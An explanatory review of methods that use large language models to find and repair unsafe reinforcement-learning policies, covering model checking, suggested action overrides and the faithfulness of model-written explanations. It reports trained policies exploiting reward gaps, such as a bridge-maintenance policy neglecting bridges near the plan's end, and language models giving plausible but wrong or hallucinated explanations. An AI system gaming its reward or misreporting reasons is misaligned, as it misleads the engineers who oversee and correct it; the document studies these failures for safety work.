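# Using large language models to diagnose and repair unsafe reinforcement-learning policies after training

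## What an unsafe policy is and what it means to repair one

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a score for the outcome, and over many attempts shifts towards actions that score well. Researchers have used it to train programs to play board games and video games, and are applying it to robots, cars and power systems. A program trained this way can earn a high score and still behave in ways its owners would not accept. For example, a robot arm might smash dishes to finish its job. Training a replacement from scratch takes time and computing power, and the replacement may have the same fault. An alternative is to repair the existing program. A growing number of methods use a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for part of this work. Researchers give the model a record of the bad behaviour, ask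 what went wrong and what the program should have done instead, and use the answer to guide the repair.

### States, actions and rewards

Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Enhancing RL Safety with Counterfactual LLM Reasoning*, simulated a cleaning robot that observes five features at every step: two dirt levels, its remaining energy, how slippery the floor is and whether the room is blocked. The values of these features make up the *state*. The robot then picks one of nine *actions*, including several ways of cleaning, two ways of charging, moving to the next room and standing idle. An ordinary cleaning action, if successful, earns a *reward* of 20 times the dirt level. Changing rooms correctly earns 20, and starting to charge when the battery is nearly empty earns 10. Most other outcomes earn nothing. The run ends if the robot hits something, runs out of energy or cleans a room that is already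 clean.

The standard mathematical form of a reinforcement-learning problem is a *Markov decision process*, which consists of the possible states, the possible actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, and the rewards. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there.

A *policy* is the rule that maps what the robot observes to an action. In current work it is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights. Running the policy once produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states, actions and rewards from start to finish. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

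$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Gross and Spieker set γ to 0.99, so 20 points earned ten steps from now count for about 18. Expected return is the only criterion training uses to search for the best policy.

### How a policy with high reward can be unsafe

Safety therefore needs its own definition. The common one, used in *SafeAdapt* (2026), divides states into safe and unsafe. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (Boetius and Leue, 2024) counts a trajectory as safe only if every state along it is safe, regardless of its return. A *safety violation* means reaching an unsafe state, such as an empty battery for the cleaning robot, or, where the requirement concerns the action itself, taking a forbidden action.

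Most environments involve chance, so the useful measure is the probability that the policy *ever* reaches a violation. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the probability of a single trajectory as the product of the probabilities of the starting state, each action under the policy, and each state and reward that follows. Summing these products over all the trajectories that contain a violation gives the probability of ever reaching one.

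A policy is safe or unsafe with respect to a stated requirement, and its average reward does not show how well it meets each one. Gross and Spieker trained a robot policy that averaged a reward of 67.8 over 100 runs. They then used model checking, which works through every state the policy can reach, and found a 0.603 probability that the robot would eventually run out of energy. The same policy did far better on another requirement, with only a 0.023 probability of switching rooms when it should not.

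The reward may partly explain this. An empty battery ends the run, so the robot loses any reward it would have earned later, but the reward function includes no penalty for running out. Gaps like this are common. In *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2020) trained a policy for a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley in as few steps as possible. They then added a limit on the car's speed when it reaches the top, which the reward had not included, and the car exceeded that limit in every trajectory they plotted.

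Household robots show the same gap at a larger scale. In *OopsieVerse*, Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026) added a measure of damage to two robot simulators and trained a policy from scratch to put down a plate. The robot did this safely almost 0% of the time when trained with the task reward alone, and more than 80% of the time when the reward included a penalty for damage. They also tested GR00T, a vision-language-action model from Nvidia. Developers make such models by adapting a vision-language model, which is a language model that also takes images as input, to output robot actions (*If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, 2026). GR00T opened a microwave door in 92% of runs, but did so without damage in only 4%. The researchers had not trained it on their tasks, so this is not a case of a policy learning from a faulty reward, but it does show that a policy can have a high success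 rate and still cause damage in most runs.

A policy trained on a reward that covers the requirement completely can still violate it. In CartPole, another standard test problem, a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. The policy earns reward for every step until the pole falls or the cart leaves its track, so a policy with high reward should also be safe. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) tried to prove that each of six CartPole policies with nearly the maximum return was safe for 200 steps, and every proof failed. Their verifier is conservative, so it can fail to prove that a safe policy is safe, but for two of the policies they found runs that ended in a violation. One of those two failed from only 12 of the 100 million starting states they sampled. A test of 1,000 runs would have roughly one chance in 8,000 of including such a start.

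Training, like testing, can miss dangerous states. The agent learns from the states it happens to visit, and may not encounter the dangerous ones until it is deployed. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a policy that learned to steer around one particular corner and leaves the lane when the surroundings change slightly.

The fault also often occurs earlier than the violation itself. Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, distinguish states from which a driving policy will stay safe indefinitely from states in which the car is still unharmed but already on course for a collision. By the last step before impact, it may be too late for any action to help. König and colleagues address the same problem in CartPole by going back ten steps from each violation to find a state worth training on. A human or language model diagnosing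 a trajectory has to find the earlier step at which a different action would have prevented the violation.

### Changing the policy after training

Boetius and Leue define repair as modifying an unsafe policy so that it becomes safe while its returns stay high. Safe reinforcement learning instead builds the safety requirement into training from the start, which is the better choice when no policy has been trained yet. It is less useful for correcting one unsafe behavior in a driving model already trained on vast amounts of data because, as Guan and Li point out, such methods typically learn a policy from scratch. König and colleagues describe plain retraining as training and verifying one candidate after another until one happens to pass, and both steps require a lot of computation. A third option is a shield, which stays attached to the policy while it runs and blocks or replaces unsafe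 actions.

Zhou and colleagues base their definition of repair on that last arrangement. They pair a learned policy with a safety controller, which predicts whether the next action will lead to trouble and takes over if so. They define policy repair as finding new parameters for the policy so that the controller rarely has to step in. This alone would allow a policy that is safe but useless, so they add a stricter version, which is to find the policy whose actions differ least from the original's among those for which the controller never has to step in.

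Their valley experiment shows the difference. The original policy reached the top in 83.8 steps on average but arrived too fast. A policy that learned from the controller's interventions took 89.3 steps. The policy repaired for minimal deviation took 84.9, met the speed limit in all the runs, and never triggered the controller. This is one small problem with a simple requirement, but it shows that two repairs can both improve safety while reducing performance by different amounts.

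*Repair* means a change made after training that is meant to remove unsafe behaviour and keep the rest of the policy's behaviour, though it may not fully achieve both. In VESPA, König and colleagues retrained CartPole policies from the states their verifier had flagged. The average number of steps they could prove safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, but the average return fell from 496 to 423. Guan and Li limit this kind of loss by freezing the original driving policy and adding a correction that switches on only in states where the original is heading for a violation and the car can still recover. In simulated city driving, they report 48% fewer safety incidents, with driving performance largely intact.

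### What a language model adds

None of those repairs involves a language model, and neither did an earlier system in which people diagnosed the failures. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021), in *Interactive Explanations*, asked 13 people with no expertise in reinforcement learning to fix a program that plays a clone of *Super Mario Bros*. The researchers had designed a level in which the program failed at three points. At one of them, it ran into enemies whenever there were coins overhead. A participant could pause the game, scroll back to the frame of the failure, and ask why the program had acted as it did or why it had not done something else. The system answered by filling in sentence templates. The participant then edited the answer by choosing the features that mattered, a better action and a goal. The system trained on that situation for a few seconds and patched the policy in all matching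 states.

Twelve of the 13 participants got the program through the level, although only eight could make every change they wanted. Fixing the three bugs took about 25 minutes on average. The researchers also tried the conventional remedy of adjusting the reward and training again, which took between three and seven hours per policy. None of the eight new policies fixed the coin bug. Most participants stressed the importance of finding the exact frame where the unwanted behaviour began. The researchers also warned that patches with conflicting goals for similar states could create new unwanted behaviour. The failures in this video game were lost lives and an endless loop of jumps, but later work automates the same steps of finding a failure, explaining it, proposing a change and patching the policy.

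Large language models are neural networks with billions of parameters, trained on enormous quantities of text. *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) sorts their uses in reinforcement learning into four roles: information processor, reward designer, decision-maker and generator. A language model can help at almost any stage of a repair. It can identify the critical step in a trajectory, explain the mistake, name a counterfactual action (one the agent could have taken but did not), supply rewards or parameters for the new policy, or judge the result.

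Language models are attractive partly because their training text covers general knowledge, such as what a battery is for, that a numerical method lacks. They can also give reasons that a person can read. Boetius and Leue's proposal for repair relies on a second network that estimates how close a run will come to breaking the requirement. An optimiser can use that number, but it gives an engineer no explanation. Gross and Spieker instead described to a language model a case in which the robot moved on from a room with a dirt level of 3. The reply was that the robot had abandoned a dirty room nobody else was looking after, and should have cleaned it. *Reflective Prompted Policy Optimization* (2026) similarly argues for reading whole runs, since they can show how a policy did badly and not just that it did.

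*Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to generate explanations from only an agent's states and actions and a short description of its surroundings, so the approach works for any kind of policy. Users could ask follow-up questions, including what the agent would have done in a different situation. But language models invent things, and Zhang and colleagues found that lay readers struggled to spot the inventions. They reduced the problem by first fitting a decision tree to the policy's behaviour and giving the language model the relevant branch. Even so, a language model's explanation is only a hypothesis about the policy, whereas a "safe" result from VESPA's verifier is a proof, at least for the given model of the environment and number of steps.

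Repairs guided by a language model fall into five kinds:

- An override replaces the policy's action in listed states and leaves its weights unchanged, as when Gross and Spieker forced their robot to take the actions a language model had suggested.
- In a direct edit, the language model itself writes new values for the policy's parameters, which is how *Reflective Prompted Policy Optimization* works.
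- Further training resumes reinforcement learning with outside help; in *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a language model marks critical states and supplies actions and rewards for them, with the aim of improving a mediocre agent, not specifically a dangerous one.
- Training on pairs teaches a policy to prefer a safe choice to an unsafe one made at the same point, and *SafeBranch* (2026) collects such pairs by rewinding an agent after a hazard and having it try again.
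- A written correction changes only the instruction that a robot policy receives, and *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) tests the idea by rerunning failed attempts with a correction for the failure.

The policy under repair may itself be a language model. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats the text so far as the state, the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action, and the model's probabilities for that token as the policy. A separate model provides the reward by scoring the finished response. *Beyond SFT* (2025) uses this sort of reinforcement learning to make reasoning models respond more safely. Robot controllers and language-model agents can therefore both have unsafe policies in the sense defined above, but the same repair will not always suit both. A list of states with a replacement action for each can work for a cleaning robot whose state has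 five features, but it helps little when the state is a long passage of text that may never recur word for word.

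## Finding unsafe states by model checking and asking a language model for another action

Gross and Spieker's study of a cleaning robot states the idea of repair by language model more directly than any other in this area. A model checker finds the states in which the policy's chosen action leads straight to a violation. A language model reads a description of each of these states, explains the mistake and suggests another action. The robot must then take that action in that state, and the model checker recalculates the probability of a violation, so engineers can check whether the suggested actions make the policy safer.

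### From a policy to a Markov chain

The method needs a trained policy, a safety requirement written as a formula, and a complete model of the environment as a Markov decision process. Gross and Spieker wrote their model in PRISM, a language for describing systems that involve chance. A PRISM model lists the variables that make up a state. For each action, it gives the states in which the action is available and the probability of each result. For example, an action in state 0 might lead to state 1 with probability 0.7 and to state 2 with probability 0.3.

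A Markov decision process leaves open which action the agent takes. A policy settles that, and then only chance remains. The result is a *Markov chain*, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from each one to the next. If $Tr(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, then the chain that a policy $\pi$ induces moves from $s$ to $s'$ with probability

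$$P_\pi(s,s') = Tr(s,\pi(s),s').$$

Gross and Spieker built the chain using the method from *COOL-MC* (2022), in which Gross, Jansen and colleagues presented a tool for checking reinforcement-learning policies. The tool starts at the initial state and queries the policy for its action there. It adds every state that action could lead to, queries the policy in each of those, and continues until it finds no new states, so the chain contains only states the policy can reach.

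Checking only the states that a policy reaches can save a lot of work. In one test problem from Gross and colleagues, a taxi must deliver passengers without running out of fuel. The full model has 8,576 states, but a trained policy reached only 252 of them. The tool needs only the policy's action for each state, so it can handle a neural network of any design.

### The probability of eventually reaching a violation

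Gross and Spieker write their safety requirements in *probabilistic computation tree logic*, or PCTL, a formal language for statements about how likely something is to happen over time. They need only one of its operators, $\Diamond$, which means "eventually". A run satisfies $\Diamond\,\text{collision}$ if the robot collides with something at any point in it. The formula

$$P_{\leq 0.01}(\Diamond\,\text{collision})$$

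then requires that the probability of ever colliding be at most 1%. Without the bound, $P(\Diamond\,\text{collision})$ stands for the probability itself, which is more useful for comparing a policy before and after a repair.

The program that computes this number is Storm, an existing model checker. The calculation rests on a simple relation. Let $x_s$ be the probability of eventually reaching a violation from state $s$. It is 1 if $s$ is itself a violation, and 0 if no path from $s$ leads to one. For every other state it is the average of the values of the possible next states, weighted by how likely each one is:

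$$x_s = \sum_{s'} P_\pi(s,s')\,x_{s'}.$$

This gives one equation per state, and solving them together yields the risk from the initial state. Storm solves them numerically, so the answer has a small rounding error. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, allowed for an error of one in ten thousand. Apart from this error, the result is exact for the model, unlike an estimate from test runs.

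### Asking for another action, then checking again

Once Storm has computed the risk, Gross and Spieker extract every state-action pair that can lead directly to a violation. For each pair, they write a prompt that describes the environment and the available actions, then gives the state, the policy's action, the resulting state and the probability of reaching it. For the robot that left a dirty room, the prompt gives −1 as the dirt level afterwards, and the description includes the rule that negative values mean the run is over. In the same prompt, they ask the language model what went wrong.

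So the prompt identifies this action as a mistake, but the language model still has to infer why and choose a better one from the list. A short program extracts the chosen action from the reply, and COOL-MC rebuilds the chain with the replacement actions. Storm then computes the new risk.

The chain has to be rebuilt because a new action can take the robot to states it never used to visit. The language model suggested no actions for those states, so the original policy chooses how the robot acts there. Gross and Spieker also check all the replacements together, and the total risk may fall even if some of the replacements increase it.

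For example, suppose a robot starts in state A. With probability 0.3 it gets to state B, where its battery is nearly empty, and otherwise it finishes safely. In B the policy keeps cleaning, which drains the battery half the time, so the total risk of running out is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. In B the robot could instead try to charge, which fails a tenth of the time, or move to the next room, state C. The move always succeeds, but C has no charger, and the battery will run out there whatever the robot does.

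| Action in B | Risk at the next step | Total risk from A |
|---|---|---|
| Keep cleaning (the policy's choice) | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Charge | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Move to the next room | 0 | 0.30 |

Choosing the next room doubles the chance of failure, but anyone who looked only one step ahead would choose it because it's the only action with no immediate risk. A language model could easily make this mistake, particularly if the description left out which rooms have chargers. The second check would reveal it, because Storm follows the chain all the way through C.

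In this example, the second check can't help if the trained policy itself moves to the next room when it reaches B. The policy's total risk is then 0.30. The method extracts only pairs that lead directly to a violation, so it flags C and prompts the language model for a better action there, but none exists. The mistake happened in B, which the method doesn't flag because the step from B to C was safe in itself.

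Gross and Spieker acknowledge that their approach covers only repairs that are possible one state before a violation. One way around this limit would be to treat C as a violation too, once every action there has failed, and run the extraction again, which would flag B. They didn't do this, and each extra step back would require more prompts and another round of checking.

### What the overrides achieved

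Gross and Spieker created the cleaning environment and kept it private so that the language model could not have seen it in training. They trained one policy with deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the future reward of each action and the policy takes the action with the highest estimate. They used GPT-4 Turbo as the language model and set it to always choose the most likely next token so that its answers would be repeatable.

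They described the environment to the language model either in ordinary prose or in the PRISM code that Storm reads. They also tested a baseline that uses no language model and takes the policy's second-ranked action in each flagged state. The table gives the probability of each violation before and after the overrides.

| Violation | Original policy | GPT-4 Turbo with prose | GPT-4 Turbo with PRISM code | Second-ranked action |
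|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running out of energy | 0.603 | 0.406 | 0.422 | 0.660 |
| Charging wrongly | 0.018 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Switching rooms wrongly | 0.023 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Idling wrongly | 0.023 | 0.000 | 0.050 | 0.000 |

The energy result is the main evidence in favour of the language model. With a prose description, its suggestions cut the risk of running out of energy by about a third, whereas the second-ranked actions increased it. That increase isn't very surprising, because the policy ranks actions by a reward that doesn't penalise an empty battery, so its second choice may be no better for the battery than its first. Even with the language model's suggestions, the robot still runs out of energy in 40% of runs, which is far from safe.

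On the other three requirements, the language model with prose did exactly as well as the second-ranked action. Judging by the requirements' names, violating them mostly means taking a particular action at the wrong moment. Almost any other action would avoid that, so a language model can do little better than a crude rule. All three methods left the same 0.013 risk of charging wrongly, and Gross and Spieker don't explain why.

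They describe the results with PRISM code as poor, and suggest that language models have seen less PRISM than prose in training. The table only partly supports their description of the results. On energy, the PRISM version came within 0.016 of the prose version and was much better than the baseline. It tied with prose on charging and on switching rooms. It did clearly worse only on idling, where the repaired policy had more than double the risk of the original. That failure matters, but it came from a single policy and a single set of prompts.

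Two comparisons would have made the results easier to judge. The first is with the lowest risk that any policy could achieve in the model, which Storm can compute if the full model fits in memory. Without that figure, it's hard to know how much of the remaining risk of 0.406 was avoidable. The second is with a plain search. The robot has only nine actions, so a program could take each flagged state in turn, try the other eight and keep whichever gave the lowest risk. The language model beat a weak baseline on only one of four requirements, and might not have beaten this search.

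Gross and Spieker also didn't report whether the overrides for one requirement affected the other three or the robot's average reward. The robot may have saved energy by cleaning less.

### The explanations

Gross and Spieker present the language model's explanations as a benefit in themselves. A search over actions wouldn't explain why the original action was wrong. To assess the explanations, they read the first 44 that GPT-4 Turbo wrote about running out of energy. They judged about three quarters to be correct, meaning that both the reasoning and the proposed action were sensible.

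They concede that this judgement may be subjective, and they were judging their own method's output. With only 44 cases, the true share could be anywhere from roughly 60% to 85%, even if those cases were typical. Other researchers have measured the accuracy of such explanations more systematically, on different agents.

The second check doesn't cover the explanations. Storm checks only the replaced actions, so a good action passes even if the reason given for it is wrong. This matters if an engineer uses the explanation for something else, such as rewriting the reward before the next round of training.

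Only one reply in 99 had faulty formatting. The wording of the description made a much bigger difference. The figures in the table come from one general description used for all four requirements. With a description specific to the energy requirement, the probability of running out of energy fell to 0.265 instead of 0.406.

Both descriptions led to the same kind of override, one step before the violation, so at least 0.14 of the remaining 0.406 risk must have come from poor suggestions rather than late repair. Part of the improvement therefore depends on what a person thinks to put in the prompt.

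The check covers every state the policy can reach, so 0.265 is the actual risk in the modelled environment, even though it comes from trying several descriptions and keeping the best. In many experiments, a description chosen this way might have done well on the test runs by luck. The same description may not help a different policy.

### Where the method can be used

The procedure depends on listing every state that the policy can reach. In one of Gross and colleagues' test problems, an agent has to avoid two moving obstacles on a square grid. The agent and the obstacles each have two coordinates, so the number of states grows with the sixth power of the grid's width. On a laptop with 8 GB of memory, a 10 × 10 grid gave a chain of a million states, which took 52 minutes to build and about four minutes to check. An 11 × 11 grid also worked, but the check failed on a 12 × 12 grid, which has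 almost three million states. A bigger computer would handle larger grids, but a robot that sees through a camera has far more possible observations than any computer could list.

The policy must also be *memoryless*, which means that its action depends only on the current state. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) suggests getting around this by including the relevant history in the state, but this increases the number of states. The increase may be acceptable for a controller that needs to remember its last two actions, but not for a language-model agent in a long conversation. The tool also needs a finite list of actions, so a dose or a steering angle has to be divided into steps.

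Finally, someone has to know the environment well enough to write down its probabilities. If the real floor is more slippery than the modelled one, Storm's answer is still exact for the model, but it doesn't describe the real floor. In the sepsis study, the probabilities come from hospital records made between 2001 and 2012, and Gross warns that treatment has changed since then.

In *COOL-MC*, a study of bridge maintenance, Gross (2026) argues that a small, simplified model can still help debug a policy trained in a more complicated environment. A flaw such as ignoring one of the bridges belongs to the policy itself, so it may well appear in both environments. The exact probabilities would not transfer, and neither would a list of overrides for states that exist only in the small model.

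### Later work with COOL-MC

Gross and Spieker proposed building their method into safe reinforcement learning and trying language models that can also read images. The COOL-MC papers that followed in 2025 and 2026 mostly pursued other ideas. Of the five described here, only one uses a language model to repair policies, and those policies did not come from reinforcement learning.

The sepsis study applies the tool to a standard test problem that other researchers had built from about 17,000 intensive-care records. At each step, the policy chooses one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Storm calculated that the best possible policy in this model gives patients an 87.5% chance of survival and the worst gives 63.3%. Gross trained a policy that matched the best survival rate.

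Further analysis showed that the policy relied mainly on how much fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours, which was the most important input in 93.4% of states. A policy like this might fail on patients whose recent treatment is a poor indicator of their condition, and the survival figure does not reveal this problem. Gross did not use a language model and mentions explanations from one only as future work.

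*COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) also replaces actions and checks the policy again, as the 2024 procedure did, but a person chooses the replacements. In a study of how blood banks order platelets, Gross trained a policy that had a 2.9% chance of running out of stock within 200 steps, then changed every order of 14 units to an order of 6. This affected 11.8% of the states the policy could reach, but the risk of running out fell only to 2.87%. Gross made the change to learn what the 14-unit orders were for, not to repair the policy. Still, the result shows how easily someone can change a policy's actions in many states without fixing the cause of its failures.

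When Storm can find the best possible policy, there is little reason to ask a language model for better actions, except to get an explanation. Storm could do this in the platelet study. The policy being checked could reach only 5,209 of the model's 1,684,220 states, but the full model was still small enough to solve, and the best possible policy ran out of stock with a probability of about 3 in 10 billion. Asking a language model makes more sense when the full model is too large to solve but the part that the policy reaches is not. Even when Storm can find an optimal policy, that policy works only on the listed states, according to the sepsis study, whereas a neural network may generalise to new ones.

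Gross trained a policy to maintain three bridges on a shared budget over 20 years, using invented rates of decay. The policy had a 3.55% chance of letting a bridge fail, although the lowest achievable risk was zero. When Gross altered the policy's input so that the plan always appeared to be in its last four years, the risk rose to 7.5%. The policy had learned to neglect the bridges near the end, because a collapse after the plan ended would not reduce its reward. Gross proposes a cycle of training, checking, explaining and refining, in which a person would use findings like this to change the reward or the network. König and colleagues automate a similar step by retraining on the failures that a verifier finds.

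In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) tested language models themselves as policies. They gave five small open models, with up to about 7 billion parameters, a written description of each state and asked for the next action. One task was to cross a frozen lake without slipping into a hole. Four of the five models fell into the water with a probability of at least 0.96, compared with 0.18 for a policy trained by deep Q-learning.

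The fifth model, Mistral 7B, never fell in, because it stayed near the start. It reached only four states, too few to get to the goal, which takes at least six moves.

The only later study of repair is the November 2026 paper on weight-space programming. Gross asked two much stronger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, to write all the weights of a small neural network directly, without training. The test problems were again the frozen lake, a taxi and a simple stock market. If Storm found that a network broke the requirement, the language model edited the weights after receiving the computed probability, a sample of states with the network's actions, and one simulated run. Unlike in the 2024 study, the prompt did not mark the states that caused the violation, so the language model had to work them out from the PRISM code.

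Language models no longer seem to have much trouble with PRISM code. In all 18 runs of the main experiment, the first network the language model wrote already achieved the best possible probability, so there was nothing to repair with Storm's feedback. The models also had a prose description and may have seen these public test problems in training, so this isn't a clean comparison with GPT-4 Turbo.

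The only such repair involved a stricter requirement for the taxi, which had to complete two jobs and, until then, never carry a passenger while it had less than four units of fuel. In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote a network that met this requirement with probability 1. In the next stage, the language model was given the states in which its network's actions differed from the best ones and was asked to correct them. The share of states with a best action rose from 37.9% to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the requirement dropped to 0 because a few wrong actions remained in states that mattered for the requirement. After one round of feedback from Storm, the language model edited the weights again and the probability returned to 1.

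In this example, a repair looked like a great improvement until someone checked it. The example is also only one success, on a network that a language model had written and annotated itself. Gross suggests using the same feedback to repair policies trained by reinforcement learning, but has not yet tried it. Network size would immediately be a problem, because the language model has to write out every weight. The two models often wrote the wrong number of rows for the taxi network, which has about 1,600 weights, and the cleaning robot's network has roughly 800,000.

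## How well language models explain and judge an agent's behaviour

Gross and Spieker had a model checker to find the cleaning robot's mistakes. An engineer whose policy has too many states for that may have only a record of what it did, and can ask a language model four different things about that record:

- what the agent will do next
- what effect an action will have
- which step caused the run to fail
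- why the policy chose the action it did

A language model that is good at finding the step at fault, predicting what a different action would lead to, or identifying the policy's real reason for acting may not be good at the other two. To replace a single bad action, an engineer needs the first two. The policy's real reason matters more for a wider repair, because it determines where else the policy will make the same mistake.

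### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

An explanation is *plausible* if it makes sense to a reader, and *faithful* if it describes how the policy actually chose its action. A trajectory contains states and actions but not the calculations inside the policy network, so a language model that reads one has to infer the reason for an action, and different rules can produce the same action.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, tested this with a simulated rescue team of an engineer, who cleared rubble, and a medic, who treated victims, in a 20-room building. The researchers wrote the agents' rules by hand instead of training the agents, so they knew the true reason for every move. Some agents dealt with rubble and victims as soon as they found them, while others explored every room first. In certain states, both kinds of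 agent made the same move and differed only in their next one.

GPT-4 had to explain moves made in these ambiguous states, given either the current state alone or samples of the agent's behaviour. For agents that started rescuing immediately, it identified the strategy in 60% to 70% of cases. For agents that explored first, it got all 20 cases wrong with either kind of prompt, because it mistook them for agents that rescue immediately.

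The researchers also programmed agents that walked a fixed route and ignored both rubble and victims. From samples of their behaviour, GPT-4 predicted the next move correctly 65% of the time, but correctly identified what the agents were doing only 5% of the time. It described their movement north and south but not the reason for it. Correct predictions are therefore weak evidence that an explanation is true. The direction of the error is also a problem for safety work, since engineers usually investigate an unsafe policy because it isn't doing the sensible thing.

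Nobody knows the true reasons for a reinforcement-learning policy's actions, so an explanation can't be checked against them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that explanations produced after the fact may not match how the policy actually makes decisions, but they argue that an explanation only needs to be faithful enough to be useful. That may be enough for someone working next to a robot, but not for someone repairing its policy.

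One partial test of an explanation is to change the input it mentions and query the policy again. If the robot supposedly left a dirty room because its battery was low, a higher battery reading should change its action. Gross did something similar by altering the year the bridge-maintenance policy observed.

### Predicting actions and their effects

*Mental Modeling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) measured how well language models predict what trained agents do. The study used about 2,000 queries from seven simulated tasks, four of them classic control problems and three involving a robot arm. Each prompt described the task and listed recent states, actions and rewards. The language model had to predict the agent's next action, or the state an action would lead to. In other queries, it had to infer an earlier action or state. The models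 were GPT-3.5 and the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.

The models predicted actions better than chance in the valley-car problem that Zhou and colleagues also used. The models did worse on more complicated tasks, such as picking up an object with the arm. Lu and colleagues suggest that general knowledge about cars and hills helped the models with the valley-car problem.

For 50 steps of the car task, the researchers also proposed a next action, which was only sometimes the agent's real one, and asked whether it was right. A human reviewer marked the answers, and a program separately compared them with what the agent had done.

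| Language model | Correct according to the reviewer | Correct according to the agent's real action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 60% | 67% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 40% | 52% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 67% | 65% |

Random guessing would get about half of these questions right, so the scores are low. The columns differ because the agent occasionally acted illogically, and the reviewer counted those actions as wrong. Anyone repairing a policy has to distinguish what the agent does from what it should do, because an accurate prediction of a faulty agent includes its mistakes.

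The reviewers also sorted the errors in the models' reasoning by type. The small Llama model made 104 errors over the 50 steps, including 30 misunderstandings of the task and 25 mathematical mistakes. The larger Llama model made 42 and GPT-3.5 made 29, and both most often misunderstood the task or left out information. Very few errors concerned physics.

The models had particular trouble with continuous actions, such as how hard to push a pendulum. When they had to give the action as a number, GPT-3.5 reached at most 57% accuracy and the small Llama model 48%. When they only had to say which range the number fell in, their best scores dropped to 39% and 11%. Lu and colleagues suspect that sorting numbers into ranges required extra arithmetic.

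A longer record of the agent's behaviour improved predictions at first, but the benefit levelled off, and in some cases a longer one made predictions worse. Numbering the steps generally improved accuracy, as did describing the task and its physics.

These scores are outdated because the models are several generations old. The two models that Gross tested in November 2026 wrote optimal networks for small problems, which would be hard to do without predicting the effects of actions. The advice about format takes almost no effort to follow, though it may matter less for newer models.

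### Giving the language model a decision path

Zhang and colleagues fit a decision tree to a policy so that explanations take account of how the agent really decides. The tree arrives at an action through a series of simple tests, such as whether the agent has explored a particular room. For the state in question, a program follows the tree from the first test to the final action and writes out the tests along the way. The language model receives this *decision path* along with the action and a description of the environment.

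The path helps partly because the language model can also learn from what is missing from it. If rubble is in view but the path tests only for unexplored rooms, the model can infer that the agent is ignoring the rubble. With decision paths, GPT-4 identified the explore-first agents' strategy in 90% of the ambiguous cases where it had previously scored zero. It also recognised 80% of the fixed-route cases.

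GPT-4 was less accurate on details. It correctly named the room an explore-first agent was heading for in only 35% of the ambiguous cases. When an agent that rescued immediately was one step from its goal, GPT-4 predicted the agent's next action correctly 40% of the time. The path covers only the current decision, so it gives little information about what the agent will do after reaching the goal.

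Decision paths also reduced *hallucinations*, false statements that a language model presents as fact. Depending on the kind of agent and state, 0% to 15% of GPT-4's explanations contained hallucinations when it had the path, compared with 12% to 60% when it had only the current state. Giving GPT-4 samples of the agent's behaviour sometimes made hallucinations more common than giving it no samples. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 made more cautious claims when it had less information, which reduced hallucinations but also meant that it explained less.

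One reason the samples helped so little is that only five examples of behaviour fitted into GPT-4's prompt, according to the group's first paper on the method, *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023). Current models can read far longer records, so they might need the tree less.

The tree only approximates the policy, so a language model may describe the tree accurately and still be wrong about the policy. This seems most likely in states the policy rarely visits, where the tree has few examples to learn from, and those may be the states that lead to a violation. The method also needs inputs that a tree can test one by one, such as a list of rooms, so it cannot yet handle camera images.

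### How people respond to the explanations

In the first participant study, Zhang and colleagues showed 32 people pairs of explanations and asked which was more helpful. People preferred GPT-4's explanations to a mechanical translation of the decision path, and didn't prefer an expert's explanations to GPT-4's. A second study with 40 people had similar results.

The 2025 study asked 29 people to predict the agent's next move. They predicted better with explanations based on decision paths than with no explanation or with explanations based on samples of behaviour, and about as well as with an expert's explanation. But they didn't significantly prefer the path-based explanations to the sample-based ones. Some participants said they rated an explanation well despite knowing it didn't fit the agent's strategy, because it could have been true of a different agent. Participants also struggled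 again to spot hallucinations, which is another reason why users' approval is a poor measure of an explanation's accuracy.

*Translate Policy to Language* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the prediction test for training. A language model writes an analysis of the situation without seeing the agent's action, and is rewarded if other language models can work out the action from that analysis. Hiding the action stops the model from simply restating it, and the resulting explanations led to more accurate predictions than those from competing methods. However, the reward still favours explanations that predict well, and the fixed-route agents show that good predictions can accompany a wrong reason.

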